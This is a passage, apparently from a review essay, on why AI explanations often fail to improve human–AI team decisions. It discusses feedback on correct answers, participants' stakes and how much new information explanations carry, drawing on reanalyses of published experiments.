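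Participants may also have had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Only ten included a condition in which participants found out the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and the AI together did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did better by about the same amount, though the estimate was uncertain enough to include no benefit.

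None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to compare them, so something else could account for the difference. Feedback is also not enough to make an explanation useful. Bansal and colleagues told people after every review whether they had been right, and the explanations still helped no more than seeing the AI's confidence alone. But an experiment without feedback can't show how useful an explanation would be to a loan officer who sees, over several years, which borrowers repay.

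*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people also rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from checking it. Someone who earns a few cents for each correct answer may skip an explanation that a doctor would read carefully.

An explanation may not help if it tells people little they don't already know. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and found that the explanations gave participants little new information about the right answer. Unsurprisingly, the explanations hardly improved their judgements. In an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, by contrast, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. Guo and colleagues recommend first running the task without explanations to find out what people get wrong, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.
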